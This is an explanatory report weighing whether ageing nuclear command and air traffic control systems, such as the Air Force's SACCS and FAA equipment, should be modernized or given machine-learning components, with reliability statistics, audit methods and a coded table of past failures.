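# Whether to replace old, well-understood control systems with machine learning in nuclear command and air traffic control

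## The choice and the systems it concerns

Air traffic control and nuclear command both rely on computers, radios and software that date in part from the 1960s and 1970s. Both are high-consequence systems, meaning that a failure could cause mass death, start a war or take away a service that a whole country needs. The agencies that run them must decide what to do as the equipment ages. One newer option is machine learning, in which engineers train a program on data instead of writing out its rules. Supporters of keeping the old equipment cite its decades of service and the staff who know how it behaves. Others want to modernize because spare parts are vanishing and specialists are retiring, and some of them add that machine learning could do work the old systems cannot.

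### The floppy disks

The best-known case is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which kept its data on 8-inch floppy disks that held 80 kilobytes each. SACCS is one of several channels the US Air Force uses to send orders to its nuclear forces. Its main job was to carry emergency action messages, the orders sent to missile crews, bombers and other nuclear units. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, profiled the system in *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016). SACCS dated from 1963 and ran on an IBM Series/1, a 1970s computer. It was written in assembly language, a low-level code that usually works only on the make of machine it was written for. Defense officials told GAO that the equipment had reached the end of its useful life and that spare parts were hard to find.

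A Pentagon spokeswoman told AFP, for *US nuke force still using floppy disks* (2016), that the system "remains in use because, in short, it still works", and that the drives would be gone by the end of 2017. People closer to the machines had a better argument for them, that they were secure. Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded the missile force, told CBS News, for *Inside America's missile fields* (2014), that cyber engineers had examined the floppy-disk computers and found them "extremely secure", in part because they were so old and had no connection to the internet. Insinna, in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system ...* (2019), quotes Lt. Col. Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained SACCS: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address."

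That is a real advantage, but it comes mostly from isolation rather than age. A new computer that the Air Force kept off the internet would share most of it. Other old equipment caused problems for the same crews, who told CBS News that they often could not hear the other person on the analog phones they used for daily maintenance and security work.

In June 2019 the Air Force replaced the floppies with solid-state storage, nearly two years after the date GAO had recorded for the change. The Series/1 at the core of SACCS had by then run without interruption for more than forty years, according to *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* (Oakes, 2020). GAO had also recorded a plan to replace all of SACCS for $60 million by fiscal 2020, but in 2022 the Air Force was still calling it a legacy system and looking forward to its replacement. The service's budget request for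 fiscal 2026, as summarized in HigherGov's *Strategic Command And Control*, still listed SACCS among the systems it would sustain and included money to address shortages of parts that manufacturers no longer make.

None of this involved machine learning. New storage changes where the data are kept without changing the rules for handling a message. Modernizing a system and adding a learned component are therefore separate decisions. An agency can buy new disks without adding AI, or attach a trained model to a computer from 1976. Contracts sometimes combine the two. GovCon Wire describes one under which GDIT will move US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear operations, to a hybrid cloud and build machine learning into its data systems. That contract covers the command's general computing, and nothing in the description puts a model in the path of a launch order. When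 a contract combines both changes, it is easy to mistake a reason for modernizing, such as worn-out disks, for a reason to add machine learning.

### Old, unreadable or forgotten

A legacy system is one still in service after its technology has stopped being made or taught. Age alone is a poor guide to whether a system qualifies. GAO's 2016 list of the oldest federal systems included Compass, a military planning system that had a reported age of 52 years but ran on a 2008 version of Windows and was written in Java. SACCS had decades-old hardware in 2019, but Insinna found young Air Force programmers constantly rewriting its software, especially the parts that missile crews see. Anyone who claims that SACCS has worked for half a century therefore has to specify which version of the system they mean.

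Obsolescence is the loss of what a system needs to keep working: parts, skills, capacity, security support. A system can lose one and keep the others. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) identifies the eleven federal systems most in need of replacement. Eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known security weaknesses, but only four ran on unsupported hardware or software. The Defense Department's system, which GAO did not name, was 60 years old and still fully supported, though it used old programming languages and had no modernization plan.

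A learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers set by training it on data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing as it works. Learning AI is harder to vouch for because it can drift from the behaviour its makers tested. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency as saying that such systems "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". In this report, "learned component" means the fixed kind unless stated otherwise.

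The usual worry about learned components is opacity, meaning that the people responsible for a component cannot work out from its design what it will do. A large neural network stores its behaviour in millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. An engineer can print them all and still not find a rule for what happens when two radar returns overlap. To learn what the network will do with a new input, the engineer mostly has to run it. According to FAA slides from 2023, an advantage of machine learning is that designers can use it without specific engineering knowledge, and a disadvantage is that it is difficult to verify. The two are closely linked, because a rule that no designer wrote down cannot be checked against what was wanted. FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* finds that the established ways of assuring software do not cover the part of a system's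 behaviour that comes from data.

Old systems can lose the people who understand them, which is a different problem that people often describe in the same words. When GAO reviewed the Social Security Administration in 2016, the system that calculates retirement benefits had 162 subsystems, some still written in COBOL, a business language from the 1960s. Most of the employees who had built them were ready to retire, and the agency was rehiring retirees to maintain the old code. Perhaps nobody fully understood the system any more, but a programmer with enough time could still trace a payment through it line by line. SACCS had a milder version of this problem in its repair shop, where a few civilians with soldering irons had memorized the circuits and, Insinna reports, airmen would have needed years of training to match them.

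The two problems call for different remedies. Given time and money, an agency can restore lost knowledge by hiring and training staff and writing the manual it never wrote. No amount of staff training makes a large neural network readable, so its operators have to rely on testing it, restricting what it can do, or researching what its numbers represent. Some systems blur this distinction. A decision tree with a dozen branches is a learned component, but anyone can read it. A hundred thousand lines of undocumented assembly code may be readable only in principle, and if the operators have never read it, calling it "well understood" mostly means that they could come to understand it.

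A latent fault is an error in design or code that goes unnoticed until a rare input or event triggers it. Long service exposes the errors that ordinary operation triggers, but it is much weaker evidence about the others. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables a component and its backup together. Two identical computers protect against a burnt-out circuit, but if both run the same program and receive the same bad message, both may stop. Learned components can also fail together, since two networks trained on the same data may mishandle the same inputs.

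A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. "It still works" falls far short of one. The claim about SACCS and hackers comes closer because it is supported by a reason, but it holds only for a system with no outside connections. Rossi recognized this limit. As the Air Force prepared to bring commercial technology into SACCS, he told Oakes that it was "dangerous to assume" that his squadron could run the new systems the way it ran the old one.

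### The options

An agency with an ageing system has five broad courses open to it.

1. Keep the old system and repair it. Cason, in *3-D printing solves maintenance issue* (2022), gives a small example from SACCS. The supplier had stopped making the plastic cap for a fault light, and the only official remedy was to replace the whole component at $7,187. The squadron bought a 3-D printer and made caps for cents. Repair of this sort preserves most of the value of the operating record, which is the hours or demands a system has served together with the failures seen in them. It works until the missing part is something that nobody can print.

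2. Replace it with new conventional software, whose rules engineers write out. The agency gets code that its staff can read and parts that it can buy. It also gets new latent faults, an operating record that starts from zero, and a cutover, the move of live operations from the old system to the new one.

3. Add a learned component that advises. A model might warn a controller that a pilot has read back the wrong altitude, and the controller decides what to do about it. The model's errors then do harm only when a person accepts them. How much protection that gives depends on whether the person has the time and some independent information with which to disagree.

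4. Let a learned component act, so that it issues the instruction itself. This promises the most speed and demands the most evidence. It also requires a fallback, a simpler system or procedure that takes over when the main one cannot be trusted, and some reliable way of telling when that moment has come.

5. Use AI only to build or maintain conventional software. A model reads the old assembly code, drafts the missing documentation, translates the program into a modern language or writes tests for it. What runs in service is ordinary code. This course goes straight at the problem of lost knowledge and keeps the opaque component out of operation, provided that engineers really do review what the model produces. If the same model writes both the main program and its backup, a mistake common to both becomes a candidate for common-cause failure.

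Agencies can combine these options. A control centre might repair its radars, buy new conventional display software and add an advisory model, all in the same year. A model that advises operators, or one that acts on its own, can be added to an old system or a new one. Agencies therefore face the choice separately for each function, and it depends heavily on what happens when that function fails.

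### What the two systems must do

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, commonly five nautical miles horizontally or a thousand feet vertically at cruising altitude. They also put aircraft in order for landing and take-off, and hand them from one sector of airspace to the next. They need surveillance (radar and position reports from the aircraft), radio, and computers that match each aircraft's position to its flight plan and display it on a screen. The FAA handles about 44,000 flights a day, and it rates much of its equipment as hard to sustain. When something breaks, its traffic managers can space flights further apart, slow departures, or order a ground stop, which holds aircraft at their gates until the trouble passes. A ground stop costs airlines and passengers a great deal but endangers almost nobody. It doesn't help aircraft already in the air, which have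 limited fuel and which controllers must still bring down with whatever radio and surveillance they have left.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the sensors, links, people and procedures for warning of an attack and for ordering or withholding the use of nuclear weapons. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) gives the Pentagon's list of its five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces, and managing forces (training, deploying and maintaining them). More than 250 components share this work, from infrared satellites to telephone lines and airborne command posts. The military added them piecemeal over decades and is now replacing many of them the same way. The whole system must meet what planners call the always/never requirement. The forces must always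 be able to carry out a president's order, in any conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These two demands conflict, because whatever makes a launch easier to carry out under attack tends to make a mistaken or unauthorized one easier as well.

The two systems differ most in how much time they leave for a decision. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes. Satellites need the first few minutes to detect the launch, radars then have to confirm the track, and officers have to assess the warning and reach the president, who has only the remaining time to decide. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic weapons to shorten that time further. NC3 has no equivalent of a ground stop. The closest option is to wait. Submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack has landed, so a president who doubts a warning can decline to act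 on it. But waiting is safe only as long as the submarines, someone with the authority to command them, and a working link between the two all survive, and Cortino and Murphy note that experts frequently question whether the links would.

The systems also differ in how much anyone can learn from their past. Air traffic control does its job tens of thousands of times a day, and its faults show up in delays and incident reports. Parts of NC3 are busy too. According to Cason, the two operations centres of the squadron that runs SACCS process more than 84 million messages a year. But no American president has ever ordered a launch in response to a warning of missile attack, and no message network has ever had to carry such an order while warheads were landing. NC3's record on the task it exists to perform therefore consists of exercises and false alarms.

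## Checking whether the old system is reliable and understood

Defenders of an old system claim that it has a long record of reliability and that its staff understand it. An auditor can check both claims using the failure logs, the source code, an inventory of spare parts and a list of the people who do the repairs, and most of the arithmetic is short.

### What fifty clean years prove

The most favourable case is a system with no recorded failures. If it has a fixed chance p of failing in any given hour, and each hour is independent of the others, its chance of running n hours without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). Many values of p could have produced the same clean record, but the larger p is, the less likely that record would have been. By convention, statisticians rule out any p so large that a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty.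 Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so the largest p not ruled out is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If all we know about a system is that it has run for fifty years without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 6% a year, or 7 in a million per hour. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the time observed without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't establish that.

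Whether 6% is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. It would be excellent for a payroll system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists some of the targets for systems where lives are at stake. Airliner systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and the FAA wanted one key computer in a planned air traffic system to be down for no more than three seconds a year. Supporting the airliner figure from a failure-free record alone would take three billion hours of operation, or about 342,000 years.

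Pooling records from identical installations lowers the bound. Twenty sites with fifty failure-free years each make a thousand site-years, and the bound for any one site drops to 0.3% a year. For one site with fifty years of records, a single failure changes the 3 to 4.74 and raises the bound to about 9.5% a year, so everyone involved has a reason to dispute what counts as a failure.

For equipment used only when needed, the auditor counts uses instead of hours. A backup that operators have switched to thirty times without trouble could still fail as often as one time in ten. If they have never switched to it, the record puts no upper limit on its failure rate. Exercises make up much of the nuclear record, and they count only to the extent that they resemble the real event.

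Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is and then watches it run for a time T without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t), which is one half when t equals T. After fifty years without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of another fifty. The chance of a failure in the coming year is 1 in 51, or about 2%. This is lower than the rule of three's 6% because it averages over the plausible failure rates instead of taking the worst of them.

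To do better, the observer has to start with a belief about the system's reliability. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but its buyers can test it for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that anyone who accepts the system afterward must already have believed it would meet the requirement. The grounds Littlewood and Strigini consider for such a belief are mostly facts about the design: it is simple, it differs little from earlier designs that worked, and engineers have a sound theory of how it behaves. Most of the assurance that people credit to an old system's record therefore has to come from somebody's understanding of the system.

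Long service exposes the common faults first, and the rest emerge slowly. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Fifty years of service has roughly a 1% chance of exposing any particular fault of that kind. A program with a hundred such faults would fail about once every fifty years, each time from a cause nobody had seen before.

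Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think this reasoning is wrong for most software. They argue that programs don't corrode or fatigue, and that the chance that one fails changes with its stored data and its surroundings. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If someone had started it on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020. The rule of three would have put the chance of a failure that day at 0.2% or less. They also doubt that pooling works, since running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about the second hour. They would rather rely on mathematical proof and disciplined development, and they point out that in nearly thirty years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software built to the aviation standard failed to implement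 its requirements.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by probabilities, arguing that doubt about a system remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. This disagreement matters less for an auditor than it might seem, because nearly all of Daniels and Tudor's objections are reasons to trust a clean record less. An auditor can therefore use the rule of three to find the strongest reliability claim the record alone supports, then weaken that claim for each assumption that fails.

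### When the record carries over

Industrial safety engineers call a component "proven in use" when it has earned trust through service instead of analysis. The term comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, whose requirements for it are hard to meet. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) says a user must have, at minimum, recorded hours in service, a formal way of collecting failures that separates dangerous ones from harmless ones, a history of firmware revisions, evidence of how the manufacturer controls quality, and evidence that the application is clearly comparable. Owning the equipment for a long time provides almost none of this evidence.

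Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set an even stricter condition on inputs. The mix of inputs in the new use must be identical to the mix in the old one. Some critical software, for instance, has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Maintainers leave maintenance sessions out of the operating logs because those sessions have nothing to do with normal service. If a new user's ordinary data occasionally contain that combination, the software will enter maintenance mode and stop doing its job, even though every other input matches the logs.

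A system's inputs also include conditions in its surroundings, even ones that nobody has noticed. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Running the program with a good signal would not have revealed the dependence, no matter how many years it ran.

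Load changes more slowly, so the change is easier to miss. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) reports dramatic growth in demand for airspace since the FAA installed its older systems, and the FAA expects air travel to keep growing by an average of 6.2% a year. At that rate, traffic would double in under twelve years. A system's hours of service under 1990 traffic are therefore weak evidence of how it will handle peak traffic in 2030.

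Configuration changes can shorten a long record faster than anything else. SACCS has a central computer from the 1970s, but its storage dates from 2019 and its software keeps changing. Seven and a half years without a failure would support an upper bound of 0.4 failures a year for the storage. A software release that has run for twelve months without a failure supports a bound of three failures a year, which provides no assurance. That bound is too harsh if the change was small and the engineers can show that it affected nothing else, but the assurance then comes from their demonstration, which the auditor should ask to see.

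Finally, Ladkin and Littlewood require that users have caught every failure, including any that another fault masked. Few organizations keep logs that complete. If an operator restarts a frozen screen every Monday and tells nobody, those failures are missing from the record. A fault that would keep a standby unit from starting also goes unrecorded until somebody needs the unit.

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed because its engineers relied on software that had worked well on Ariane 4, though the new rocket flew differently. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up after about 40 seconds. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's attitude and movement, whose software was practically the same as Ariane 4's. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from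 a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which has a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, and the number exceeded that limit. The unit's computer then shut down, as its specification required. The backup, which had identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

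The routine aligned the unit on the launch pad and served no purpose in flight. The engineers of earlier Ariane models had let it keep running after liftoff so that a late pause in the countdown would not require 45 minutes of realignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it. The board presumed that the team kept the routine because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That is the standard argument for leaving old code alone, and following it left the fault in Ariane 5's software.

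The project's partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits. An auditor of a legacy system should ask for the same document. If nobody can produce one, the engineers don't know under which conditions the system's past reliability stops being a guide.

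### Who still understands it

Since the operating record supports only a modest claim of reliability, the auditor has to examine how well people understand the system as carefully as the logs. The easiest first step is to find out whether the agency has the source code and whether it matches the program in service. Engineers can check the match by rebuilding the program from the source and comparing the two versions. A difference may be innocent, such as a change of compiler, or it may mean that someone patched the live system without recording the change.

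Documents need a different check, because a manual can describe what a system does without explaining why it is safe. The Ariane engineers had looked for the kind of fault that destroyed the rocket, and found seven variables whose conversion could overflow. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four, reasoning that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three small enough. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal velocity, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no direct reference to the reasoning in the source code. The volume of other paperwork had effectively hidden it from outside reviewers. Assumptions like this are much harder to recover than the code's behaviour once the people who made them have gone.

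Ladkin and Littlewood pass on a story about a maintenance error in Linux, the open-source operating system. Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up because the leftover contents help to seed the random-number generator. Somebody took this for an oversight and wrote code to clear the memory. The random-number generator stopped working properly, and important functions failed too. Old systems collect oddities like this one, and a newcomer can't tell which of them matter.

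An auditor should also check whether enough people know how to maintain the system. The FAA considers 105 of its air traffic systems hard or possibly hard to sustain. It told GAO that 62 of them were difficult to maintain because it struggled to find employees with the right knowledge. For one system, most of the experienced staff had retired, and the few who remained had only part of the expertise and were at or near retirement age. Some technicians covered areas hundreds of miles across. The auditor should ask who the experts are and when they are likely to leave, then watch someone else carry out a repair from the manual, because a failed repair would mean the agency has been relying on the experts' memory.

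A more direct test of understanding is to have staff predict what the system will do. The auditor picks some unusual inputs, such as a garbled message, two simultaneous alarms or a clock that jumps backwards. The staff write down how they expect the system to respond to each, then run the inputs on a test copy. This works just as well on a neural network as on forty-year-old assembly code. Staff who keep guessing wrong about the old system do not currently understand it, even if its code is easy to read.

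Wrong guesses about how the system will behave also suggest that repairs to it are risky. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without failure. People are most likely to make a bad fix when they don't understand the code, so as the experts leave, each patch weakens the system's past record as evidence of reliability more than the last one did.

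### What age is doing to it

The rule of three also assumes a constant chance of failure, but that chance rises as hardware ages and spare parts run out, even though the software itself doesn't wear out. If capacitors are drying out and connectors are corroding, the failure-free years at the start of the record come from equipment in better condition than the equipment in use now.

The FAA has the most complete public survey of such problems. After an outage of its pilot-notice system halted departures nationwide in January 2023, it rated 138 air traffic control systems from A to E by how well it could keep them going. The ratings, as GAO reports them, come out like this:

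| Rating | Meaning | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| A | Significant shortage of spares, too little money for upkeep, and little or none for refreshing the technology | 51 with A or B ("unsustainable") |
| B | Significant shortfall in upkeep money or capability | counted with A |
| C | Possible shortfall, but money is available to refresh the technology | 54 ("potentially unsustainable") |
| D | Between C and E | 33 with D or E |
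| E | No sustainment problem | counted with D |

The ratings measure how hard it will be to keep a system working, and all three of the bad grades depend partly on money. Rating a system "unsustainable" does not mean it is unsafe today. FAA officials told GAO that the assessment had satisfied them that they had enough backups to avoid a catastrophe. GAO found that 51 of the 138 systems were unsustainable and another 54 were potentially unsustainable. *Audit Finds Federal Aviation Administration Delinquent in Cybersecurity Practices* (2026), from the think tank FDD, wrongly states that GAO found all 105 "unsustainable".

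The ratings are only loosely related to age. Of the 105 systems in the bottom three grades, the FAA had deployed 73 over twenty years earlier, including six over sixty years earlier. It had installed the other 32 within the past twenty years, four of them as recently as 2020. Thirty-one of the 105 had none of the problems GAO associates with ageing, such as scarce parts, scarce experts or failure to meet current needs.

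GAO then picked out 17 systems as especially concerning. All were unsustainable and critical to safety and efficiency, and none was due to be replaced for at least six years. Their median age was 30, but three were only 2, 6 and 7 years old. The two-year-old system was rated A, the worst rating, while the oldest, at 50, was rated B. GAO withheld the systems' names, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong with the young ones, though it can't have been decades of wear. A new system, including one built around machine learning, can become unsustainable almost at once if nobody budgets for its spare parts and upkeep.

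The FAA meant the ratings to guide its spending, but officials told GAO that they finished the assessment too late to use it in the 2024 update of their plans. In *Air Traffic Control*, GAO's testimony to Congress in March 2025, Krause (2025) reported that the FAA had agreed to tell Congress how it was reducing the risks of its critical unsustainable systems but had not yet done so.

Scarce parts are the easiest problem for an auditor to quantify. GAO relays several examples from an independent safety review. Manufacturers no longer support the most common type of instrument landing system, which guides aircraft on final approach. Replacement antennas are no longer available for the beacons that locate aircraft en route. FAA technicians were taking apart spares for one out-of-production system to reuse the components.

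Suppose a control centre has 12 spare circuit boards of a type that nobody makes any more, and that three boards fail in an average year. Because failures arrive irregularly, the centre cannot count on the four years of supply that dividing 12 by 3 suggests. If failures come independently at a steady average rate, the number over four years follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 12. The centre runs out when a thirteenth board fails and there is no spare to replace it. The chance of that is about 12% within three years, 42% within four and 73% within five. To keep the four-year risk below 5%, the centre would need 18 spares.

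The chance of running out of spare boards depends heavily on things that an inventory leaves out. If wear raises the failure rate from three a year to four, the chance of running out within four years rises from 42% to 81%. If failures stay at three a year and the centre has a technician who can repair half of the failed boards, the chance falls below 1%. The civilians who kept SACCS running with soldering irons were therefore worth more than a large stock of parts, and losing such people to retirement could raise the chance from below 1% to 42% even if boards failed no more often.

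The supply of spare boards also has to last until the replacement system arrives. GAO found that the FAA planned to take an average of 12 years and 8 months to finish deploying 11 modernization investments. At three failures a year, a system would need 38 spare boards over that time, and more if the failure rate turned out higher. A manager with 12 should be looking now for another source, or for an engineer who can design a modern board that fits the old slot.

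### Whether old code is harder to attack

The operating record is almost useless for estimating the risk of a successful attack, unlike the risk of a breakdown. The rule of three depends on future inputs resembling past ones, but an attacker looks for inputs that nobody has ever sent. Fifty years without an intrusion may mean that the system is hard to break into or that nobody capable has tried.

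People disagree about whether software becomes more secure with age, like wine, or less secure, like milk. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They started with the version released in May 1998 and followed it through fourteen later versions over seven and a half years. For each reported flaw, they searched the old source code by hand to find when the flaw first appeared.

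Ozment and Schechter counted 140 flaws, of which 87, or 62%, had been there from the start. Old code also made up at least 61% of the lines in the final version, so its large share of the flaws seems to reflect how much of it there was and isn't evidence that the older programmers were worse. Developers fixed 55 of the 87 original flaws during the first seven versions and 32 during the next eight. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports declined, but the decline was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws.

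OpenBSD therefore became more secure with age, though slowly. But its developers had audited the code thoroughly before the study began and kept looking for flaws throughout. *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, by Rescorla, had looked at other software earlier and could not rule out that people went on finding flaws at a constant rate for years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox web browser. Both programs became more secure with time, though newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. Software seems to improve when people spend years looking for flaws and fixing them, and an old message-handling program that nobody has opened since 1985 has not had that work.

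Ozment and Schechter acknowledged a weakness that affects all such studies. They could count reports of flaws but could not measure how many people were searching, how long they spent or how good they were, so a falling count can mean either that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking for them.

Research on the "honeymoon effect" suggests that the discovery of software flaws depends heavily on the people searching for them. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied the period from a program's release to the disclosure of its fourth flaw. New releases tended to go some time before anyone disclosed the first flaw, which they attributed less to the quality of the code than to attackers' need to learn their way around it. They also found that reused old code contributed heavily to how many flaws people found and how quickly, so on this account old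 code is risky partly because attackers already know it.

Anyone can buy commercial software and take it apart, so attackers can become familiar with it. The software in a nuclear message network is old but unfamiliar to outsiders, so the period before attackers know it well enough to find its flaws may have lasted for decades. Its operators can reasonably claim that few attackers know the software. They should not count on that lasting, because an attacker who obtains a copy or a retired engineer's notes can begin to learn it.

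AI models have made it much easier to learn where old code is flawed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which the developers then fixed. The flaw dated from around the start of Ozment and Schechter's study, so their count missed it, as did all the scrutiny that made OpenBSD their example of a system that improves with age. If code that experts have inspected for a quarter of a century still contained such a flaw, an agency has little reason to assume that its own uninspected code has none. Defenders can use the same models, and have the advantage of already holding the source code. An agency can have a model search a copy of the old program on an isolated machine, and ask its engineers to confirm and fix any flaws it finds.

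Finding flaws is only useful if somebody deals with them. In April 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of the 45 FAA systems that would do the most harm if compromised. According to FDD's summary, the FAA was using outdated security standards and failing to track and fix weaknesses it already knew about. The FAA blamed limited funds, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations, and promised to carry out all four of the auditors' recommendations by the end of the year.

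Isolation, the defence that the officers who ran SACCS relied on, can make up for much of this. An auditor can check it physically by tracing every cable that leaves the room and listing everything that people carry in and plug into the machine, including maintenance laptops, replacement drives and software updates.

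## Sorting past failures by cause: age, change or opacity

People who argue about replacing an old system usually also cite failures elsewhere, such as a worn-out telephone line that left controllers without radar, or a new warning radar that reported the rising Moon as a missile attack. Among the best-known cases, obsolescence has contributed to more failures than opacity has, but changes to working systems and undiscovered faults have each contributed far more often than either. We can infer very little from the count for opacity, because hardly any learned components have yet controlled anything whose failure could ground a country's aircraft or raise a missile alert.

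### How to code an event

News reports tend to give each failure a single cause. An analyst who wants to compare failures should record six facts about each one:

- the trigger, meaning the event that set off the failure that day
- the age of the part that failed, which may differ greatly from the age of the system around it
- any latent fault that let the trigger do so much damage
- any recent change in the chain of events, including a repair, a test, a move or a new installation
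- whether the operators could work out what was wrong while it still mattered
- the time from the first symptom to normal service

The analyst then assigns one or more causes to each event. Age counts as a cause only if a new copy of the same part would probably have kept working, or if missing spares, skills or support made the failure worse. If a technician misconfigures a forty-year-old router, the resulting failure is not due to age. Opacity counts only if engineers with the full design and plenty of time could not have worked out what the component would do. Operators' confusion during the event is not enough to meet this condition, so diagnosis has its own entry. Two people should code each event independently and publish their disagreements so that readers can see which entries are guesses.

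Here is the method applied to eleven events.

| Event | Trigger | Age of failed part | Latent fault | Recent change | Diagnosed in time? | Recovery | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot notices, January 2023 | Contractors deleted files | System about 30 years old | Backup copied the damage | Database maintenance | No | Overnight | Change, latent fault, perhaps age |
| UK flight plans, August 2023 | One unusual flight plan | 5 years | Mishandled duplicate place names | None | No | 6 hours to repair, over 9 to lift limits | Latent fault |
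| Newark approach, April 2025 | Data line failed | Old copper line | Backup line did not take over | Control room moved in 2024 | Loss obvious, cause traced later | 90 seconds, then weeks of delays | Age, change, latent fault |
| Philadelphia circuit, September 2026 | Primary circuit failed | Unknown | None known | Builders had cut the backup | Only after the primary failed | Unknown | Loss of backup, perhaps age |
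| US ground stop, November 2026 | Router installation | New device on an old network | Message flood could spread | Yes | Not for hours | 4¾ hours | Change, latent fault, perhaps age |
| Thule radar, 1960 | Moonrise | Weeks | No filter for Moon echoes | New radar | Judged false, cause found later | Minutes | Change, latent fault |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data on live screens | New in service | No barrier between test and live data | Test under way | Judged false, cause found later | Minutes | Change, latent fault |
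| NORAD, June 1980 | Chip failed | Unknown | No check on message contents | None known | Judged false, cause found in days | Minutes, but it recurred | Latent fault, perhaps age |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | About a year | No filter for the reflections | New satellites | Judged false, cause found later | Minutes | Change, latent fault |
| 50 US missiles, 2010 | Circuit card came loose | 1990s electronics | One control centre could jam the others | Card badly fitted | Partly | Under an hour | Change, latent fault |
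| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | False sensor reading | Months | Reliance on one sensor | New flight-control function | No, in both crashes | 20-month grounding | Change, latent fault |

Latent faults appear in ten of the eleven events and change in eight. Age is a fairly clear cause of one and a possible cause of four more. Opacity in the strict sense appears in none. The count for latent faults is somewhat inflated, because engineers who investigate a serious failure nearly always find something in the design they wish had been different. The count for change treats a new system as a change. It falls to five without the three new systems that were doing their ordinary work (Thule, the Soviet satellites and the 737 MAX).

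### Backups that failed with the system

The US pilot-notice system warns crews of hazards such as closed runways. When it went down in January 2023, the FAA paused departures until about 9 a.m. WYSU's *Domestic flight departures resume after FAA restores its safety system* (2023) gave an early count of more than 4,000 delayed flights and 800 cancellations. The FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files, as NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) recalls. The workers had been trying to synchronize the live database with its backup, and both were damaged. Mike McCormick, a former FAA official, said in an interview broadcast by WYSU (2023) that such a system should never have a single point of failure.

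The software was about thirty years old, but a new database that copied every change straight to its backup would have spread the deletion just as quickly. The FAA's immediate remedies were a delay before one database updates the other and a rule that a second person must be present for such work, neither of which required new equipment. Many people blamed the software's age, and it may have slowed the recovery, so the table lists age as a possible cause.

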